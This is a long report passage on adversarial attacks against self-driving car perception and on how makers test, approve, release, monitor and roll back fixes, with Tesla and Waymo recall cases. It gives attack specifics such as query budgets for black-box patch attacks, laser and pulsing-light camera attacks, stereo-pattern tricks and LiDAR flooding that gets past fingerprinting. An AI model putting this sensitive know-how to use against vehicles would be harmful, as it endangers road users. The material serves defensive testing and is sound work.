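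An attacker who can read a detector's scores doesn't need its weights to fool it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes small changes to a patch, keeps those that lower the score, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. The attack suppressed the main object in 77.5 percent of pictures on YOLOv5, 89.7 percent on Faster R-CNN and 59.1 percent on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector.

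The paper gives two median query counts for YOLOv5, 49 and 1,079. Even 1,079 queries would take only 36 seconds at 30 images a second if the attacker can feed the images in directly. With a real sign, and five minutes for each new sticker and drive past, they would take about 90 hours. The attacker would probably need more attempts than that, because the dashboard shows only whether the car recognised the sign, not the score.

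The patches were large, at a median of 120 by 120 pixels on YOLOv5, and each was designed for one picture. A patch that size would completely cover a distant stop sign 40 pixels wide. In the only physical trial, a printed patch on a bottle disturbed the detection from about half a metre away. The study shows that attackers don't need the model's weights, but it does not yet show that they can hide a road sign this way.

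A maker can distort scores or keep them out of diagnostic interfaces. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that shifts the scores to lead the attacker in the wrong direction. Because the shift is always the same, averaging doesn't remove it. The defence did better than two older ones against two adaptive attacks, which is limited evidence.

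Secrecy and frequent updates slow attacks down, but they don't justify calling a weakness closed. An attacker can buy one car, try each new release as it arrives and publish the first sticker that works. The maker already has the model's weights, so testing with full access takes little more effort than testing without it.

### A test protocol

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of language models, draws the same lesson from vision research, that nobody should regard a defence as robust after testing it only on a fixed set of attacks. For a carmaker, a sound test has these steps:

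1. **State the threat model before testing.** It should give the attacker's goal, the largest patch as a share of the sign, the number of patches, the distances, light and speeds, and the software release and computer. The attacker knows everything except the random numbers the car will draw.
2. **Run the controls.** Drive past a clean sign, past the reported sticker with the old software, and past the same sticker with the new software. Try the sticker on the copy of the old model retrained without a defence.
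3. **Attack the whole updated system.** Include the filter, the tracker and any new rules in the optimisation. Use several methods, including one that needs only scores, and check for the warning signs listed above.
4. **Hold out whole families of attack.** If engineers trained the fix on noisy stickers, they should test it on natural-looking posters, clothing patterns and projected light, as far as the threat model covers them.
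5. **Print the strongest attacks and test them on a closed track**, at normal driving speeds.
6. **Give an independent team the weights, the code and enough time**, and let it choose its own attacks.

Engineers should judge the fix by its worst result. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Average robustness improved, but under the worst attack the models did worse than random guessing. Once engineers have adjusted the fix in response to a held-out family of attacks, they need a new family for testing, because the old one has become part of the training.

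Physical trials matter because defences can rank differently in them than in simulation. Jedi was the best of the nine defences in Zhang and colleagues' digital test of the jointly designed clothes, but only fifth when people wore them. Outside testing matters too, because AdROD did much worse in another organisation's challenge than in its designers' own road tests.

For each sign the car passes, the team should score what the car does as well as what the detector reports. It should record whether the car stopped before the line, how late it braked, and whether it braked unnecessarily. Cao and colleagues explain that AP can mislead here because it collapses if a patch splits a pedestrian into several small boxes, or shrinks the box to the upper body, even though the car would still brake. Their own measure counts an attack as successful only if no box touches the pedestrian. This matches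 collisions better, but it counts a whole picture as a success if one of several pedestrians disappears, and it doesn't account for how long the pedestrian stays hidden.

The maker also has to decide beforehand how low the attacker's success rate must be for the fix to pass. If 1,000 affected cars pass a sign every day, a sticker that works on 1 percent of passes makes about ten of them miss it. To be 95 percent confident that a given sticker works on fewer than 1 percent of passes, the team needs 299 test passes without a success. That result applies only to the sticker tested, so the team has to search for the strongest sticker before the driving tests.

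| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The reported attack still works on the updated car | Open |
| The reported attack fails, but the team finds another within the threat model | Narrowed |
| The reported and held-out attacks fail, but nobody has run an adaptive attack, or that attack showed a warning sign | Not shown to be closed, so treat it as narrowed |
| An independent team with full access stays below the agreed success rate with every method, on the computer and on the track | Closed, for that threat model, release and computer |

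A certified defence can replace the search for new attacks, but only for the signs and patch sizes that its proof covers. Without a proof, calling a weakness "closed" means that capable people looked hard for a working attack and found none, so the maker should record how many people looked and for how long. A new attack method can show that the weakness is still open even if the software has not changed, and each new release needs its own test.

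## Approving, installing and monitoring the update

Once a fix has withstood an informed attacker on the test track, the maker has to check that it breaks nothing else and, in some countries, get an authority's approval before sending it to cars. The maker then has to find out whether the update has removed the weakness from cars on the road, which neither Tesla nor Waymo has found easy.

### Regression testing

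On 10 April 2026, Tesla's engineers learned that one of their own cars, running software release 2026.8.6, was showing its rear camera image late. For up to 11 seconds after the car woke up, the camera streams could fail to reach the computer that runs the display, so a driver who reversed immediately saw a blank screen. Tesla stopped sending the release to customers that day and sent a corrected one, 2026.8.6.1, on 11 April. By then, 218,868 cars had received the faulty version.

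An earlier update introduced the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator on 4 May, leaves the cause field blank but lists release 2026.8.6 as the recalled component. All the affected cars have the Hardware 3 computer, and Tesla built the last of them in January 2024, more than two years before the release, so they must have left the factory without the fault.

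Tesla estimated that all of these cars had the defect, but by 1 May it had found only 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, about one for every 7,500 cars. A blank screen is much easier to notice than a half-second delay in detecting a cyclist, so a maker can't rely on its customers to find regressions in perception.

The cheapest test is to run the old and new software on the same recorded drives and list every object that only the old software found. Retraining is especially likely to cause such misses. Detecting a change in rare errors takes many recordings. If the old software misses one stop sign in 1,000 and the new software misses two, a test on 1,000 signs will probably show no clear difference. On 10,000 signs, the old software would miss about 10 and the new about 20, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large.

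Ten thousand ordinary recordings may contain only two or three police officers directing traffic, so a good average would hide a failure on all of them. Engineers therefore need a separate test set for each kind of rare, dangerous scene, with its own limit on new errors. They also need to consider how close the car is when an error occurs. Losing a pedestrian for three frames at 80 metres rarely matters, but losing one at 15 metres may leave too little room to brake.

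Tests on recordings don't cover the whole car. Tesla's fault appeared on only one kind of computer and only in the first seconds after start-up, so a test of the detection model would have missed it. The maker has to test the finished release on real cars with every hardware version it supports, from a cold start and with a hot computer. It can then run the new model in the background in customers' cars, as Tesla has done. This tests the model on scenes that nobody thought to record, but it can't show how the driver behind would react if the car braked differently.

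### Who has to approve the update

In countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, an authority approves each type of car before the maker can sell it. Because a later update can change something the authority approved, UN Regulation No. 156 requires the maker to assess whether the update would alter the approval documents, whether the original test results still cover the car, and whether a changed function affects the approval. If the update affects the approval, the maker must get the approval extended before sending the update. Otherwise the maker can send it, but must keep a record of the update's purpose, the systems it may affect and the tests it passed.

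The maker carries out this assessment itself, and the result depends little on the size of the update. Retraining a model used only to display traffic lights on the dashboard changes millions of weights but might need no new approval. Making the tracker wait for 15 detections instead of 3 changes one number, but it delays emergency braking, which the authority tested when it approved the car. A 2026 proposal at UNECE would align the update requirements in the separate regulations on driver assistance and automated lane keeping with those in No. 156.

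Security fixes also come under UNECE's cybersecurity regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). The maker has to monitor cars already on the road and, when a threat needs a response, mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. This duty lasts until no car of the type is still in use. The regulation defines mitigation as any measure that reduces risk, so an update that only narrows a weakness could satisfy the duty, as could switching a feature off.

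Regulation No. 155 has an annex of threats that vehicle makers must consider. *What is UN R155?*, a summary by the car security company VicOne, lists attacks on a vehicle's sensors among them, but the annex does not mention attacks on a neural network. Other entries concern false messages sent to the car. SAE International's *UN R155* (2023) records a proposal to clarify those examples, and SAE's expert said that cryptographic authentication might be a good remedy for spoofing. That works for messages from other vehicles, which can carry a signature, but not for a stop sign, which has none.

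A maker could go further and argue that stickers fall outside the regulation. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats "to electrical or electronic components", and tape on a sign touches neither. Mobileye made a similar argument when it said the taped speed limit sign was not an attack. An authority could reply that makers must also consider "other relevant threats" beyond those listed in the annex. The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples, but cars approved under the EU's vehicle rules are exempt from that requirement.

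In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and nobody approves a car or an update in advance. A maker that finds a breach of a federal safety standard, or a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of crashes, has five working days to report it to NHTSA and must repair the cars for free. Tesla decided on 27 April that the rear-camera delay was a breach and filed its report on 4 May, five working days later. A maker must file even if it has already sent the fix, so a recall can cover cars that have already been repaired.

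The rear camera was an easy case legally because the standard requires the picture to appear within two seconds, so nobody had to argue about how dangerous the delay was. No US standard sets how reliably a car must read a stop sign under attack, so such a weakness can only count as a defect, and somebody has to show that the risk is unreasonable.

NHTSA's handling of "phantom braking", in which Teslas slowed sharply for no visible reason, suggests how hard that can be. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports covered about 25,900 of 695,000 cars, but the investigators found no collisions. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, after more than four years, without requiring action. It cited the low hazard to drivers but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

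A recall does not require a crash, though a weakness to a sticker that nobody has used on a public road would be even harder to call a defect. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars after two researchers took control of a Jeep remotely, even though no criminal had used the method. Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their behavior around school buses, although there had been no collisions. The argument for calling the weakness a defect would be strongest for a driverless car, where the maker cannot point to a driver who should have intervened.

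China checks updates earlier than the United States does. Under a February 2025 notice from its industry ministry and market regulator, carmakers must file every over-the-air update with the ministry before sending it. If an update changes the car's registered technical parameters, the carmaker must first amend the registration, and an update that adds or alters automated driving at level 3 or above needs approval. Most driver assistance is level 2, so a fix for its perception system would usually need only the filing. If the update removes a safety defect, the carmaker must also report it as a recall.

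| Rules | Before release | Attacks on perception |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations No. 155 and 156 | Approval if the update affects something the authority approved, otherwise the maker's own recorded assessment | Sensors named in No. 155, models not |
| United States | No approval | Not named in recall law |
| China | Filing for every update, approval for some | Not named in the 2025 notice |

The most specific text is NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance, which is voluntary. In it, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, false LiDAR and radar signals, and inputs that trigger false positives in machine learning.

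### Releasing in stages

A maker can limit the damage from a regression by sending the update to a small group of cars first. Suppose a fault occurs on one drive in 10,000 and each car makes three drives a day. A first group of 1,000 cars makes 3,000 drives a day, so the fault occurs about once every three days and has about a 95 percent chance of appearing within ten days. By then, about three drives will have gone wrong, compared with 180 on the first day if the maker had sent the update to 600,000 cars at once.

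Releasing the update to a small group of cars first works only if the maker can detect the fault. Tesla's customers reported the blank screen so rarely that a first group of 1,000 cars would probably have produced no reports. The cars therefore have to record relevant events themselves, such as hard braking that the driver overrides, or signs on the map that the camera doesn't detect. The first group should also include every hardware version, and cars in snow as well as sunshine.

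A slow release carries a risk that does not arise with ordinary software faults, because an attacker can learn from a car in the first group what the maker fixed and then attack the cars still waiting. Limiting the update to 1,000 cars for ten days may be sensible if only one research team knows about the weakness. If somebody has already published the sticker, the maker may do better to run longer tests on recordings and then release quickly.

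### Reaching the cars

By the time Tesla filed its report, more than 99.92 percent of the recalled cars had loaded the corrected software, leaving at most about 175 without it. That is a high share for 23 days, but the recall covered only cars that had installed release 2026.8.6, so all of them had recently accepted an over-the-air update. A weakness present since a model left the factory also affects cars in underground garages, cars with a lapsed data connection and cars whose owners keep postponing updates. A maker should expect to reach fewer of those.

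Owners have some say in when an update is installed. Under Regulation No. 156, the maker must tell the driver what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take. If installing it while driving might be unsafe, the maker must ensure that the car can't be driven during installation, so an owner who needs the car soon has a good reason to wait.

Many cars cannot receive this kind of fix over the air. Their maps and entertainment may update wirelessly, but the front camera, often a sealed unit from a supplier, accepts new firmware only through a workshop's diagnostic equipment. Dealer recalls in the United States have typically taken months to reach around 70 percent of the affected cars. The rates are lower for older cars that have changed hands.

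Other cars get no fix because the maker has stopped supporting them. Support can continue after production ends, as Tesla's correction for cars built up to January 2024 shows. Regulation No. 155 requires a maker to manage a car type's risks until the last one is scrapped, but it does not require the maker to keep writing new models for an old computer. In the United States, the right to a free repair ends 15 years after the first sale.

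Suppose a fleet has one million cars. The maker can update 60 percent remotely, dealers have to update another 20 percent and complete 70 percent of those, and the remaining 20 percent cannot be updated.

| Group | Cars | Fixed | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated remotely | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Updated by dealers | 200,000 | 140,000 | 60,000 |
| Not updatable | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
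| Whole fleet | 1,000,000 | 740,000 | 260,000 |

The table assumes that every remote update succeeds. At Tesla's success rate of 99.92 percent, another 480 cars would remain exposed, and at 95 percent, another 30,000. Raising the dealers' completion rate from 70 to 90 percent would protect 40,000 more cars. Making half of the unsupported cars repairable by dealers would protect 70,000 more, with the completion rate still at 70 percent. For this fleet, which cars the maker supports matters more than how many reminder letters it sends. The 740,000 cars counted as fixed have the new software, but if the update only narrowed the weakness, a new sticker could work on all one million.

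The update system is itself a route of attack, and it is more powerful than a sticker because someone who can install software could replace the detection model on every car that accepts the file. VicOne's summary of the UN annex lists two such threats, manipulation of the software before the update process and attacks that block the rollout. An attacker who already has a working sticker could block the rollout to keep cars on the vulnerable version. Uptane's signed metadata expires after a set time, so a car cut off from updates can at least detect that its information is out of date. Signatures protect a file on its way to the car, but they don't help if an intruder alters the model at the maker before it is signed. Such a change is hard to spot because a model's weights are only numbers, and a model that fails on a single chosen pattern could pass every regression test. Makers therefore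 have to guard their training data and build servers as carefully as their signing keys.

### Did released fixes hold?

Waymo owns its robotaxis and can install an update on all of them, so failures after a fix are unlikely to come from cars that never received it. Its trouble with school buses began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights would sometimes drive on because the software classified it as being in the bus's way.

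Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, during the rollout.

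Waymo believed that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about the changes. The district asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

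The November update had corrected the car's reasoning about blocking the bus, but a later incident was caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer, which the update could not correct. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, describes a robotaxi in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

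In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The problem therefore continued after November 2025, but the update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix and nearly a year had passed since. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026, but schools were closed for the summer during part of that time, and citations depend on someone catching the car. The evidence fits an update that removed one cause of the behaviour and left others, as also happened with Waymo's motorway closures.

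Tesla's case is harder to judge because outsiders do not know which cars have the fix. Since mid-2021 Tesla has moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the image. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, with Full Self-Driving in such conditions. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system warned of its poor view only immediately before impact or not at all.

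Tesla began work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had sent it out or to which cars. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA suspects that this led to under-reporting.

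In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. In its letter to Tesla of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked which hardware and software versions have the newer features, and whether each crashed car had them. It also asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents, and whether the definition has changed over time, which would make comparisons between versions of little use.

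The letter describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect degraded vision and warn the driver, rather than a failure to see the road. If NHTSA took the same view of an attack on a supervised car, a maker might satisfy the agency with software that recognises an implausible image and hands control back to the driver in time, even if the detection model remained easy to fool.

A more recent crash shows how little outsiders can learn about the software involved. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), investigators had not confirmed this, and police had not released the car's model or software version. By then the analysis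 of poor visibility covered an estimated 3.2 million cars.

Two other Tesla cases look better, though neither proves that the updates worked. Tesla released updates against phantom braking in February and March 2022, and reported incidents were down to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. But NHTSA also found that complaints rose when the problem was in the news, so some of the decline may reflect less news coverage. The other case concerns Summon, which lets an owner move a parked car by phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in which snow covered the cameras and the car did not detect it. Tesla sent out four updates to its blockage detection in January 2025, the later ones to catch cases that the software was still missing. Two more updates that year improved how the cars detect gates and other objects.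 NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, and it did not report any test of the updated cars.

All these investigations rely on crashes, complaints and citations, which are poor ways to monitor a fix against an attack. A driver who brakes for a stickered sign may not notice that the car missed it. After each release, the maker can repeat the track tests with the reported sticker and with newly designed ones. If owners have agreed to share the data, it can also look for places where many cars fail to detect the same sign. A sticker or an overgrown hedge could cause these failures, so someone has to inspect the site.

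### Rolling back

If the update does harm, the maker can restore the previous version, but this brings back the weakness after the update has drawn attention to it. A secure update system rejects older versions to stop attackers from reinstalling them, so the maker has to send the old software as a new release with a higher version number. In countries that apply the UN rules, the maker also has to assess that release like any other update.

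When the rear camera failed, Tesla sent a corrected release within a day instead of going back to an earlier one. This is usually better if engineers know what is wrong. With a retrained model they often won't know, and retraining it again may take weeks. A maker can prepare by keeping the old model in the car's storage, if there is room, or by giving a filter or new rule its own switch, so that turning it off changes nothing else.

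Whether to roll back depends on which harm is larger. Suppose 600,000 updated cars each drive 40 kilometres a day, and the update causes one needless emergency stop per million kilometres, or 24 a day across the fleet. If nobody has ever seen the sticker outside a laboratory, the maker should probably roll the update back. But if somebody has put the sticker up at a junction that 500 of these cars pass every day, and it hides the stop sign from 70 percent of cars without the update, rolling back would mean about 350 missed signs a day. Attentive drivers would notice most of those signs themselves, but driverless taxis have no such backup. The maker could then keep the update on the taxis and withdraw it from the supervised cars until the new version is ready.

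## Weaknesses that need new hardware or a new design

Some weaknesses remain after every software update because they come from a lens, a shutter, a laser or the car's computer, or from the basic design of the driving model. An update can still make most of them harder to exploit. If the sensor still records accurate information about the scene, better processing may recover it, but if the attack wipes out the real signal, software can only detect that it is missing.

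### Cameras that record a scene in pieces

Because a rolling shutter records a picture row by row, a short flash reaches only the rows that are collecting light at that moment and appears as a stripe. The number of rows it marks is roughly

rows = (e + τ) / r

where e is the time for which each row collects light, τ is the length of the flash and r is the delay between one row and the next. If r is 20 microseconds and e is 1 millisecond, a very short flash marks about 50 rows of a 1,000-row picture.

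Software can lengthen the exposure from 1 to 10 milliseconds. The stripe then covers 500 rows, but each row also collects ten times as much ordinary light, so the stripe is only a tenth as strong relative to the scene. The longer exposure blurs the picture, because a car at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres during it instead of 1.4. In bright sunlight it may also wash out the picture.

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such a stripe to trigger an adversarial patch. The patch is harmless until a laser aimed at the camera adds a coloured stripe to the picture, which makes the model err. The attack succeeded 91.9 percent of the time on average at 50 metres. TPatch, an earlier design that used sound to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, succeeded 59 percent of the time at 7 metres. These rates measure the output of detectors and classifiers, not the behaviour of a car.

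The trigger lets an attacker pick one victim while every other car reads the sign correctly. A maker that searches its fleet's data for signs that many cars miss would therefore find nothing, and so would an engineer who drove past the reported patch without the laser. But the attack is hard to carry out, because the attacker needs the same camera model as the victim's car, some knowledge of the perception model, and a laser that stays on the lens as the car approaches. Scattering inside the lens also held the success rate to 41.8 percent until the researchers measured it in real camera frames and designed the patch around it, which raised the rate to 94.4 percent.

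A filter can look for bands that line up exactly with the pixel rows, and a carmaker can add striped pictures to the training data. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against laser attacks on car cameras that is meant to run in real time. A global shutter prevents the bands because it exposes all rows at once. A flash then brightens the whole picture evenly, although a strong enough one will still blind the camera. Switching to a global shutter requires a new image sensor, and rolling shutters are common. Liu and colleagues name one rolling-shutter sensor used in Tesla's cars and one used by Mobileye.

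Many cameras also use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. They take several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merge them, so that one image shows both a dark road and bright headlights. The exposure times can differ a thousandfold, as in one published sensor that combines 43 milliseconds with 0.043. The merging software assumes that the light stays the same throughout.

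*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) broke that assumption with a pulsing light. With the two exposures above, a very short pulse is a thousand times more likely to fall in the long exposure than in the short one. The exposures then give conflicting measurements of the scene's brightness, and the merged picture can come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

The researchers tested seven cameras indoors, with the light 2 metres away. Under the pulsing light, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and about a third from a home security camera were at least 80 percent darker than under a steady light of the same brightness. The security camera also switched on its own night lighting in all ten trials with the pulsing light, but never under steady or randomly flashing light, so the timing of the pulses mattered. Other cameras mostly gave brighter pictures or lost contrast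 in places. One camera that did not merge exposures still had more than a quarter of its frames at least 50 percent darker, so merging does not explain every effect.

An eighth camera was in a parked car running OpenPilot, with the light 3 metres in front of it. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 percent of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot normally showed a blocked path when an object was ahead. Under the pulsing light it showed no path, though the researchers could not observe what its internal software had detected.

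In simulation, the effect weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8 percent at any distance. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds. The evidence so far therefore concerns stationary or slow cars at night, such as a robotaxi waiting to pull away.

Domeke and colleagues also tried a software remedy that leaves out any exposure whose brightness is abnormal. In 756 simulated night scenes with a corrupted long exposure, it detected every corrupted exposure without rejecting clean ones, and it cut the median brightness error from 60 to 13 percent. But they corrupted only the long exposure, and they used their own merging software because commercial cameras don't output the separate exposures. The unoptimised code added 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the 33 milliseconds available at 30 pictures a second.

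A carmaker can add such a check only if the exposures are merged in firmware that it or its supplier can change. If the merging is built into the chip, the fix is a sensor that captures all the exposures at once, for example with pixels split into two light-sensitive parts. Domeke and colleagues do not expect their attack to work on these sensors, which leave no gap between exposures.

### Tape and scratches on the lens

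An attacker who can touch the car can alter the light before it reaches a sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes "Perspective-Shift Attacks", which researchers from Munich presented at the USENIX VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular tape over a camera or LiDAR. Both sensors can be reached from outside the car, and few drivers check them for tape. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a small scratch produces streaks of light that distort estimates of distance.

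These attacks are more dangerous than covering the lens, because a black picture is easy to recognise as a fault. Software can detect some of them. A scratch stays in the same place in the picture while the scene moves, so a few seconds of driving may be enough to reveal it. Tape that shifts the whole view would leave no such mark, but the camera would then place objects in different positions from a neighbouring camera or LiDAR. Once the software detects a problem, the car can warn the driver or prevent a driverless trip from starting.

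An over-the-air update cannot remove tape that an attacker has stuck to a camera lens. Moving the camera behind the windscreen protects the lens, but the attacker could put the tape on the glass instead. Robotaxi companies can more cheaply have staff inspect and clean the sensors between shifts.

### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A stereo camera estimates distance from two lenses placed side by side. The software finds the same detail in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. The distance is

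Z = f × B / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and s is the shift. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 12 centimetres, a shift of 12 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

Stripes make the match ambiguous. If a stripe repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres, fit almost as well as the correct 12. Small imperfections can determine which match scores best. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, traced the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, and showed that an attacker can use it to control the estimated distance quite finely.

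The same weakness appeared in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one camera, the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers projected a checkerboard pattern onto the back of a vehicle. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

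Existing defences failed, but a software change may be enough, even though the problem starts with the sensor and affects every kind of software tested. Both pictures still contain the correct match, and the software chooses the wrong one. The proposed defence checks the similarity scores, which can reveal that several matches are almost equally good. It changes the classical algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid selecting a wrong distance, and modifies the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. The approach was tested in simulation and on a real vehicle.

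A carmaker could send both changes over the air. They would also help in ordinary traffic, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same mistake without an attacker. The maker would still have to test the check against patterns designed to get past it. The check can show that 7.5, 10 and 15 metres are all plausible but not which is right, so the software has to use the edges of the object, its movement over time or another sensor to decide.

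A third lens would reveal the correct distance in most cases. If it were 30 centimetres from the first, the correct shift would be 30 pixels, and the nearest wrong distances would be about 8.8 and 11.5 metres. Ten metres would be the only nearby distance consistent with the shifts in both pairs of lenses.

### False and missing LiDAR points

Most car LiDARs fire a laser pulse and time the echo. The distance is

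d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the object 30 metres away. A basic receiver cannot distinguish its own light from anybody else's, so a pulse from an attacker that arrives after 67 nanoseconds becomes a point 10 metres away.

To draw a chosen shape, such as a false car, an attacker has to know where the LiDAR is measuring at each moment. This is possible with first-generation units, which scan in a fixed pattern, but many newer ones randomise the timing of their pulses. Takami Sato, who led a 2024 study of both generations, said that injecting a chosen pattern "works only on first-generation LiDAR systems", according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes how false points can make a vehicle misjudge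 its own position, also recommends LiDARs with random timing. It presents a software defence too, which suppressed sudden jumps in the vehicle's estimated position.

Erasing an object requires less knowledge. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses, and the LiDAR records those instead of the real echoes. Sato's team used this attack to hide five cars from newer LiDARs.

Some newer LiDARs add a fingerprint. They send pulses in pairs and accept an echo only if the gap between its two pulses is the expected one. Manufacturers introduced this to stop the LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but it also blocks much of the flood. Some false pulses still get through by chance. If they arrive every P nanoseconds and the receiver accepts any gap within τ of the expected one, the chance of a match is about

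2 × τ / P

With a tolerance of 10 nanoseconds and one pulse every 1,000 nanoseconds, the chance is 2 percent. With 25 times as many pulses, it is 50 percent.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, raised the pulse rate by more than that factor. They also built a roadside device that tracks a moving car from 110 metres away. A LiDAR is easier to track than a camera because its laser shows up on an infrared camera. They tested the device on a private road with a car travelling at 60 km/h, and the basic flooding attack removed at least 97 percent of a pedestrian's points in every ten-metre stretch from 70 metres down to 20. They give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed.

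The results against a LiDAR with fingerprinting were less clear. The table shows them at 60 km/h, along with how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Detected without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 m | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 40 to 50 m | 70 percent | 100 percent |
| 30 to 40 m | 53 percent | 87 percent |
| 20 to 30 m | 49 percent | 50 percent |

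Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack, so the attack made almost no difference. A car that detects a pedestrian at 30 metres and needs 20 metres to stop has 0.6 seconds to react, so fingerprinting left it a slim chance of stopping in time in this test. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's limited effect to their receiver, which often failed to pick up the LiDAR's laser, and they expect a better one would improve the attack.

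They also attacked a small driverless vehicle running Autoware, open-source driving software, with an older LiDAR that scans in a fixed pattern. Under attack, the vehicle drove into an inflatable car at 5 km/h. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The equipment is expensive and so far works only on flat, straight roads, but the researchers saw no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads. Before publishing, they warned companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars.

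Software can recognise a flooded LiDAR fairly easily, because the points look random, and the car can then slow down. Repairing the data is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes flooded data as nearly random noise, with no structure that software could use to recover the scene. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full light signal that the receiver records before turning it into points. A maker could send such software only to cars whose LiDAR outputs that signal.

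A firmware update might add random timing to an older LiDAR if the firmware controls when the laser fires. It is less likely to add fingerprinting, which also requires a laser that can fire two pulses within a few hundred nanoseconds and a receiver that can time both. Sato and colleagues treat newer units as mandatory and do not suggest updating old ones. They urge manufacturers to strengthen random timing and fingerprinting in newer units as far as possible, which could be done through firmware on some of those units.

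Sending twice as many LiDAR pulses doubles the laser power, which may harm people's eyes. Dividing the same power among more pulses shortens the LiDAR's range.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a LiDAR chip that strengthens the fingerprint without extra pulses by varying the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. Both pulses travel the same path and fade equally, so the ratio of their strengths stays the same. If a false pair matched the gap half the time and the ratio one time in ten, only 5 percent would match both.

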